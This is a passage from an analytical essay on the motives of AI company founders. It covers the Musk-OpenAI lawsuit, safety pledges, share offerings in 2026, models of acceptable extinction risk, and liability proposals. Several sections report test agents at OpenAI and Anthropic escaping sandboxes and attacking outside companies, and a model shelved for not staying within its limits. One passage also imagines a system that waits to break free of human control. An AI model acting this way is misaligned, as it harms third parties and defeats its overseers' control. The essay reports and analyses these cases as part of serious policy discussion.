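The same evidence also reflects badly on Musk. Brockman wrote in 2017 that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", so he was worried about control as well as money. In an email that September, later made public through the litigation, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the proposed structure could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI. In the same email, he told Altman that he didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman. Sutskever was therefore privately worried about both men's desire for control eight years before Altman wrote about the "ring of power".

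In early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or making OpenAI part of Tesla, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year. His explanation at the time was that OpenAI had little hope of competing with Google without Tesla's resources. He may well have been right, and Brockman also thought that OpenAI needed much more money, but Musk's proposal would have put him in charge.

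Musk's later conduct is also open to both readings. In February 2023 Altman texted him that his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised, but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He founded xAI, a direct competitor, the same year. Two days before the trial he messaged Brockman to find out whether OpenAI wanted to settle. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk answered that "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America", according to a court filing that Newsday described. OpenAI's lawyers said the exchange proved he was trying to damage a competitor, but the judge didn't admit it as evidence.

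Musk asked for damages of up to $150 billion and wanted them to go to charity, which counts against the simplest financial motive, that he wanted the money for himself. He could still have had a competitive motive, because breaking up OpenAI would have helped xAI whoever received the damages.

The case ended on May 18, when a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and Musk sued in 2024. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company should have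 known much earlier.

Both sides overstated the result, because a finding that Musk's claim was late confirms neither side's statement. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves and that the only question was when. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI's appeal to the same court is in a separate case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

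### Cooperation, the board crisis and the exit agreements

In 2017 Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise it on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, in an April 2026 article that Alexander quotes, that Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

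If this is accurate, one of OpenAI's founders cared more about winning than about preventing a race, at a time when preventing one would have required very few companies to agree. But the account rests only on Hedley's memory of conversations almost nine years earlier, and he isn't neutral. Amodei, who hired him, now runs OpenAI's main rival, and Hedley has since campaigned against OpenAI's conversion into a business. Brockman's questions also have an innocent explanation, because OpenAI could not have led a coalition if it had run out of money.

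OpenAI's board crisis is weaker evidence about attitudes to catastrophe than people often assume. On November 17, 2023, the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The employees who demanded his return had money at stake, but they were also being asked to accept a drastic decision without being told the reason. Altman fought hard to keep a job that gave him no equity, which could reflect a desire for control, loyalty to his staff, or a belief that he was the right person to lead the company.

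The exit agreements are clearer evidence about OpenAI as a company. In May 2024 the news site *Vox* reported that departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not do so, and it released former employees from the promise. Ordinary corporate habits could explain the agreements, since many companies dislike public criticism, but whatever the intention, they gave the people who knew most about any danger a financial reason to keep quiet.

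### Warnings and share offerings in 2026

In 2026, the two leading private AI companies prepared to go public while warning that their technology might escape human control. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how closely the two followed each other during the summer. The table adds events from earlier and later in the year.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
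| --- | --- |
| February 24 | Anthropic's new safety policy takes effect, without its earlier promise to pause |
| June | Anthropic files confidentially for a share offering; three days later it says it is on a path towards self-improving AI and that the world needs a way to slow or pause |
| June, less than a week later | Altman and Pachocki say OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher; OpenAI announces its own filing the same day |
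| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits responsibility |
| Late July | Anthropic discloses that its own test agents attacked outside companies |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk agree that development should slow |
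| September 28 | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against the suspicion, raised by the dates in June, that the company was using fear to sell shares. If it had been, we would expect it to emphasize the danger most in the document written for investors. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the prospectus does warn that AI could help create new bioweapons and evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Alongside these warnings, it suggests a market of about $40 trillion. But Mowshowitz found that it mentions the danger to human existence only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like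 a normal company as possible.

If he is right, Anthropic was more open about the danger with the public than with the people buying its shares. That counts against the theory that it invented the danger to impress investors. It also suggests that the wish to sell shares affected how much Anthropic said, though lawyers write most of a prospectus and tend to prefer familiar language.

The business plan is harder to reconcile with the warning. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. So in June it asked the world for a way to slow down a process its business needs. Anthropic would say there is no contradiction because it wants everybody to slow down together and can't do it alone, but a company that never intended to slow down could say the same.

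The February change concerned what Anthropic would do alone. Its earlier policy had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers, which it had believed in some form since it was founded. But the old promise was valuable only because it would apply even when keeping it was expensive. Anthropic dropped it about four months before filing to sell shares, when keeping it was becoming very expensive. Self-interest would explain the change as well as the stated reason does.

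The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of poor control more than of greed. OpenAI was running more than 1,200 agents on systems it thought were cut off from the internet. Some found a way out, and hundreds took part in the attack, which OpenAI at first failed to notice. OpenAI admitted responsibility within about a day of tracing the attack to its agents, but many details took more than a month to come out. No executive could have wanted this a few weeks after filing for a share offering. The more serious charge, which also applies to Anthropic, is that the rush to compete left too little time for checking.

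Researchers at Anthropic first took the incident as proof that their own approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic then discovered that its agents had also attacked outside companies, because it and a testing partner had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. The researchers weren't lying, but they had interpreted an ambiguous event in their employer's favour and were proved wrong within days. It is a small example of the sincere but self-serving judgement that researchers have found in other industries.

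Money was only part of what drove the race that summer. OpenAI's researchers set an unreleased model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, after hearing rumours that Anthropic had solved one. When they thought the model had succeeded, they called each other excitedly and celebrated on the company's messaging system. Most of them would probably have been just as excited even if they had owned no shares in the company.

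### Coxon, Kokotajlo and those who stayed

Coxon resigned the same day. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first equity would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

Coxon's loss is difficult to calculate. Alexander thinks it was probably millions of dollars. But companies usually release equity in stages over several years, so waiting two more months would have given him only the first part, and he would have had to keep working at Anthropic to earn the rest. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* shows that he attacked both companies in the same post, which counts against the idea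 that he attacked Anthropic to help OpenAI. If enough people had listened to him, his OpenAI shares would have lost value.

More than 115 million people or automated accounts had viewed his post by the following day, and fame can lead to books, speeches and jobs. But he could have waited two months and also received some equity, so his timing weakens the selfish explanation. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares before leaving.

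His sacrifice is strong evidence that he believed what he said about the danger, but not that he was right about the companies. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do later, including skipping steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. This account is more moderate than the phrase "gambling with our lives", and competition explains it at least as well as greed does.

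Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million that he already owned when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. OpenAI later promised not to take the money, so he apparently kept it. We can still infer nearly as much about his motives, because he decided before OpenAI changed its position. He has since become a well-known campaigner, but it is hard to believe that he risked $2 million to further a career at a non-profit.

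Most people who share these worries have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" if it made survival 1% more likely, Hindustan Times reported. Nobody has offered him that exchange, so he gave up nothing by saying this, though he may mean it. Safety researchers can reasonably think they do more good by staying, and Hubinger's public agreement with a critic seems unlikely to have been an attempt to please an employer about to sell shares.

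Resignations also come mainly from researchers, who lose less control by leaving than a founder would. Coxon gave up four months' work towards some shares, whereas Amodei would give up a say over one of the most powerful companies in the world. Even if they had the same values, we should expect far more resignations like Coxon's.

### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's founders have not resigned, but they have promised to give away most of their wealth by donating 80% of their equity. The pledge is worth about $112 billion at the offer price, the figure that Canelakes (2026) uses in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. A month earlier, Sataua had valued it at nearly $80 billion, based on the last private share price. The difference of more than $30 billion comes from the higher share price, and nobody gave away any shares in between.

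Nobody can yet say whether the founders will keep their word. They and the other largest shareholders can't sell most of their shares for up to 365 days after the offering, The Tech Portal reports, so the first serious test may not come until late 2027. But at least one founder planned to donate within weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Amodei has less excuse to wait before donating the $280 million he received for shares he sold in the offering, because it is already cash.

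Keeping the pledge would cost the founders far more than a good reputation is worth to most people. Amodei alone would give up nearly $16 billion at the offer price. American tax rules reduce the cost of donating shares, but a founder who donates 80% of his fortune still ends up poorer. The announcement is weaker evidence of motive than the donation would be, because a founder who announces a revocable pledge immediately gains public approval and help in recruiting idealistic staff, but gives up the money only if he follows through. A selfish founder could therefore make the same announcement, though he would be much less likely to hand over the shares.

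The history of such promises gives some reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Amodei discussed which charities do the most good while sharing a car as doctoral students. If he remembers correctly, their interest in giving began before they founded their company, so they didn't invent it for the share offering.

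Anthropic itself has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Together with the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, this would bring the total for public purposes to roughly a fifth of its shares. All of Anthropic's owners bear the fund's cost, so it is a larger sacrifice than most companies make. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, and unlike a normal American charitable foundation, the fund won't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year or publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic says it will report on the fund's work and won't use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

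The founders' gifts would reduce the danger from Anthropic's models only if they paid for work on reducing it. A founder who sincerely wanted to spend his fortune on curing malaria could release a risky model early to have more to spend.

### Pauses and the model OpenAI shelved

A company that delays a model makes a sacrifice more directly connected to the risk. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, after more agents had got past their restrictions, it also paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

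These pauses must have slowed OpenAI in a competitive race. But OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its own agents while preparing to sell shares, and another attack could have led to lawsuits and new laws, and frightened investors. A purely selfish board might well have ordered the same pauses, so they are evidence that OpenAI can stop when it has to, but not strong evidence of its motives.

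The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly stronger evidence. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI gave up the revenue from a finished or nearly finished product when it badly needed good news for investors. Outsiders couldn't see the tests, so a reckless company could have released the model anyway.

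Self-interest could explain this too. A bank doesn't want to buy an agent that might access systems it was told to leave alone, so the flaw made the model harder to sell as well as dangerous. A better test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model that customers love and only its own safety researchers worry about. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has ever done so.

After the share offering, when he had new shareholders to satisfy, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In his message on the first day of trading, he promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety, Hindustan Times reported. He also spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable. That loss gives him a personal reason, unrelated to shares, to want faster medical progress, and it could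 also make him impatient.

The promise will mean more as Anthropic's bills come due. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue in the latest quarter works out to about $68 billion a year. So Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered, and a long delay would frighten the people who run it.

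But Anthropic isn't about to run out of money. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales brought in roughly $105 billion more. Together, these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, even if its customers paid nothing, though the larger bills come later. It could also keep selling its existing models while it delayed a new one. So for the next year or two, Amodei can afford a pause much longer than six weeks. If his researchers ask for one and he refuses, it will more likely be because he fears losing the lead than because he is short of cash.

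## How much risk would the public accept?

Hardly anyone has asked the public how much risk from AI it would accept, although critics of AI founders assume it would refuse the risks they take. Economists have calculated how much risk a typical person ought to accept, regulators have set limits for older dangers, and pollsters have asked people whether AI worries them. Their answers differ widely, partly because the level of risk people would accept depends heavily on what they would get in return.

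### What extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. He asked how long people should keep it running.

A year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, roughly six times what she consumes in a year. Call that ratio v, the growth rate g and the yearly chance of extinction δ. Another year of AI adds g to consumption and costs δ × v on average, so people should continue as long as

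v < g / δ

which is 10 in this example. At first v is only 6, so the AI is worth the danger. But v rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and extra years of life matter more. They should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time there is a one-in-three chance that everyone is dead. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the danger were 2% a year, they shouldn't start at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

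In a second model, people face all of the risk on the day they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. Jones calculated the highest risk they should accept for growth of 10%, with and without a medical benefit.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk for faster growth alone | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
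| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth, delivered immediately, would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer life makes far more difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts the future slightly, so this raises the value of life by a third rather than doubling it. By the formula for the risk threshold, somebody whose life becomes worth a third more should accept a risk of up to 25%, which accounts for nearly all of the 26.5% in the bottom row. Bostrom reached 97% in the same way, by assuming much longer lives.

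Musk's estimate of 10% to 20% is therefore more risk than a cautious public would accept if it expected only wealth in return, but less than it would accept if it expected to live twice as long. Critics and defenders of the founders could both cite Jones, depending on whether they believe medicine will extend lives that much.

Economists also disagree about γ. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed calculated that research on how the value of life rises with income implies a figure of 0.3 to 0.8, which would make people more willing to accept risk than anyone in the table. Jones prefers figures above 1 because he finds the implication of lower ones unappealing: at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth.

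The table also assumes that people must take the AI now or never. If waiting would make it safer, they might sensibly refuse a risk well below these limits.

### What a 1% risk is worth in dollars

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, took it as given that companies will build advanced AI and asked what people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

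In Jones's central case, even unlimited spending would remove only half of a 1% risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half as much. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for ten years. When he varied the assumptions in ten million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the danger was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. He estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of national income to limit a pandemic with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. None of these figures counts future generations.

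We can use the same price to estimate what risk a benefit would justify. If Anthropic keeps 2.2% of the value it creates, everyone else gets about $6,100 each, as calculated earlier. At $10 million a life, that compensates a person for a 0.06% chance of death, or about 1 in 1,600. People in poorer countries put a lower price on risk, and at $1 million a life the acceptable risk rises to 0.6%. Adding the benefits from other AI companies might raise it to a few per cent. But these prices come from decisions about small risks and become less reliable as the risk grows, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

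Lashkari asks whether human extinction is worse than the sum of everyone's individual deaths. If it is, because it also ends everything people hoped to leave behind, Jones's limits are too high. Lashkari also points out that people may dislike not knowing the odds. Someone who hears estimates from 0.1% to 10%, and can't tell which to believe, may act as if the worst one were true.

### Would a typical person build it at all?

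In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that an average person would sometimes prefer that nobody build AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people can. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, this person should accept an immediate extinction risk of only about 1 in 100,000 with γ at 2, but 45% with γ at 1.

The first figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's limit for the same γ, mostly because of one starting assumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Someone that rich has almost nothing left to gain from growth. A year of her life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Putting Jones's value of six into their formula raises the limit to about 8%.

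Even at 8%, a typical person would turn down a 10% risk if AI offered her nothing but wealth, so the broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Critics of the industry shouldn't rely on the figure of 1 in 100,000, however, because it no longer holds.

These models also suggest that founders might accept more risk than the public because they are less risk averse, even if their personal stakes are the same. In slides for a talk in July 2025, Jones wondered whether "entrepreneurs are not very risk averse", and Growiec and Prettner make the same guess about the heads of AI companies, based on their past success in business, but nobody has measured it. If they are right, a founder with a γ of about 1 would accept a 35% risk and an ordinary person with a γ of 2 would refuse anything above 4.9%, even if both stood to gain exactly the same, so taking away the founder's shares wouldn't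 close the gap. Wealth alone should have the opposite effect. Jones's reasoning implies that rich people should gamble less than poor people because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, which would make billionaires the most cautious people in the industry.

### What regulators allow

Regulators decide how much danger a company may impose on people who live near a nuclear plant or chemical works. In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the upper limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Below that limit, companies must still reduce the risk wherever reasonably practicable. The regulator regards about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a stricter goal in 1986, that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' ordinary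 risk of dying in an accident, or about 1 in 2 million a year.

To compare these limits with an AI leader's estimate, we have to put them over the same period. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at more than 10% within ten years. If the yearly risk, y, stays constant, then

(1 − y)^10 = 0.9

and y is about 1.05%, or 1 in 95.

| Danger | Chance of death in a year | Chance of death over ten years |
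| --- | --- | --- |
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| American goal for people near a nuclear plant | About 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| Hubinger's estimate for AI, at its minimum | About 1 in 95 | 10% |

Hubinger's minimum is 100 times the British upper limit and 20,000 times the American goal. A 10% risk spread over 75 years would still be about 14 times the British limit.

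This comparison understates the case against AI because the limits apply to one person's chance of dying, and regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The British guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if experts expect it more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. But the comparison also leaves out the difference in benefits. People can get electricity from other sources if a power station isn't built, whereas some people hope AI will double their lifespan. Regulators allow much more dangerous things when the benefit is large and the person agrees, as with surgery.

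Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to measure both differences in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared deaths per hour of exposure with rough estimates of the benefits in dollars, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when somebody else imposes them. He also found that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. If that were a reliable rule, an activity five times as beneficial would justify 125 times the risk, which is more than the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the British limit.

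But Starr assumed that people accept whatever risks they live with. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people directly and found that respondents considered many existing risks too high. People may put up with a dangerous factory because they can't afford to move. Voluntary risks also tend to be familiar and to kill a few people at a time, so Starr may have partly mistaken dread of new and catastrophic risks for dislike of imposed ones.

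That distinction hardly matters for AI, because an extinction risk would be imposed, unfamiliar and catastrophic. Only the people building AI would be choosing that risk. If Starr was even partly right, founders will tolerate more danger than the public simply because they chose it.

### Worry, pace and trade-offs in surveys

Some polls measure worry about AI but not how much risk people would accept, since a person can see a risk of extinction and still think it worth taking. In autumn 2026, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey asked Americans about possible consequences of AI's growth. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for the hacking of secure computers and 65% for the loss of many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates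 more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of 3,543 Australians surveyed by text message in October 2025 said AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years.

Polls about pace are more useful. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Support for slowing down predates the frightening summer of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

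A CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults on September 16–18, 2026 comes closest to measuring a trade-off, because it covered AI's benefits and competition as well as its dangers. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop its development completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). It's hard to see how the country could both slow down and stay ahead of China unless China slowed too.

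People answer differently when pollsters ask about superintelligence. In a September 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans, 63% said regulation should actively prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned both this and the other 2023 poll. Together, these surveys suggest that many people want to keep useful AI but do without superintelligence, which the leading companies are trying to build.

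People may want to slow AI development because they accept less risk than founders do or because they think the danger is larger, so surveys showing that the public wants a slower pace don't establish that it has a lower risk threshold. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers, "In your opinion, what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" Voters were more likely to want a slower pace, but they also rated the risks as more probable and more harmful. They might therefore accept the same level of risk as the researchers but believe that AI exceeds it. The researchers may also be unrepresentative, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part.

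The closest measure of how much risk the public would accept is a 2025 Australian survey, in which 94% of 933 people expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). A passenger's risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight, so taking ten flights a year for ten years carries a total risk of about 1 in 300,000. Hubinger's estimate is at least 30,000 times that. Noetel (2026), one of the survey's researchers, argues that people want AI to have its own safety regulation, as aviation, nuclear power and medicines do. But people can ask for aviation-level safety without considering what they would give up for it, and they might settle for less if it delayed a cancer cure by ten years.

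No good survey seems to have asked people for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for a stated benefit. If one did, the answers might vary greatly with the wording, since few people have practice distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

### Can anyone consent for everybody else?

In Jones's second model, even the most cautious person should accept a launch that has a 5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise doubles life expectancy. Someone who judges actions only by their expected results would say that a company may therefore launch without asking the public.

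Medicine follows a different rule. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help her, because the decision is hers. By that rule, a good expected result wouldn't entitle a founder to go ahead without people's consent. He also can't assume that everybody wants the benefit, since some people don't want to live to 200.

A ban on imposing any risk without consent would be unworkable, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, later proposed that we may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since pedestrians also ride in cars and eat food that lorries deliver. Superintelligence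 meets it much less well, because a few people would impose the risk on billions who could not impose a comparable risk in return and have no guaranteed share of the benefits.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts. The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's dangers, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing them.

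Still, requiring everyone to agree would give each person a veto. Somebody dying of a disease that AI might cure could fairly say that people who delay AI are imposing a risk on her. Whether AI is delayed or not, some people will face a danger they didn't choose, so the choice has to be collective. Häggström's demand for a solid majority is one way to make it.

Election results are poor evidence that voters accept a chance of extinction. Founders can argue that voters chose governments that allow them to continue their work, and this has some force because elected governments regularly permit dangerous activities on everyone's behalf. But an American voter chooses between two parties on dozens of issues at once, and the Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue. People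 in other countries, who would die in the same catastrophe, have no vote in American elections.

Mass use of AI products is an even weaker form of consent. In the survey that The Pulse of NH reported, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society, so many people evidently benefit from a technology they think is harmful overall. Their use of it is evidence that they gain something, which should raise estimates of how much risk they would accept, but paying for a chatbot isn't agreeing to whatever the company builds next. A customer who objects also can't protect herself by cancelling her subscription, because the next model would endanger her as much as the customers who kept theirs.

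## Ways to make decision-makers bear the harm

People can't avoid the danger by refusing to use a company's product, so protecting them requires rules that act on whoever makes the decision. A rule can change what a founder gains from success, what he loses in a disaster, what he believes about the odds, or whether he gets to decide. Most proposals try to increase what he would lose in a disaster. They are least effective at deterring risks of extinction, because the founder would die too, and a court could add little to that loss.

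### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks lawsuits should be the main way to govern AI. He argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI. He was responding to legal scholars who see liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil identifies two obstacles to making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The first is that victims currently have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care, and courts don't count not building a system as a reasonable precaution. He would remove this obstacle with strict liability, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities. The second is that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes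 too large for anyone to pay for.

His solution is to charge for the catastrophe before it happens. Suppose an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been disastrous. The court would make the company compensate the victims, then add punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. In a simplified version, let q be the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do and w the chance of a near miss. The company faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe if the punitive damages, D, satisfy

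w × D = q × H

or D = q × H / w. Take the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, which has an expected cost of $500 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, the damages should be $50 billion, which a company as valuable as Anthropic could pay. If near misses are as rare as the disaster itself, the damages should be $5 trillion, and nobody could collect them.

No company could pay damages that match a large risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of more than 7,000 times Anthropic's value at its offer price. Even if a near miss were certain to come first and cost the company its entire value, the damages would cover an extinction risk of only about 1 in 73,000. But damages can change behaviour without matching the risk exactly, because a company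 that expected its first near miss to bankrupt it would try very hard to avoid one.

That helps only if preventing near misses also prevents catastrophes. Weil would therefore award these damages only to the extent that precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. In the comments on his own summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that the scheme would work poorly if decision-makers expected few warnings, and that companies might learn to eliminate warnings without making catastrophe much less likely. The most dangerous systems may produce the fewest near misses. The Noema article describes the worst case, a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control.

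The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of event Weil has in mind. If a court had made OpenAI pay for the harm a more capable swarm could have done, OpenAI could have responded by studying why its agents attacked, or merely by making its test environment harder to escape. Only studying the cause would do much about a future system that could escape any test environment.

American law is also far from allowing such damages. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely permit punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would usually have to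 stay under $100 million, far below the $50 billion in the example.

### Giving an insurer a veto

Weil would also make companies buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could then train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it. This could restrain even a founder who sincerely underrates the danger, because he would still have to convince the insurer.

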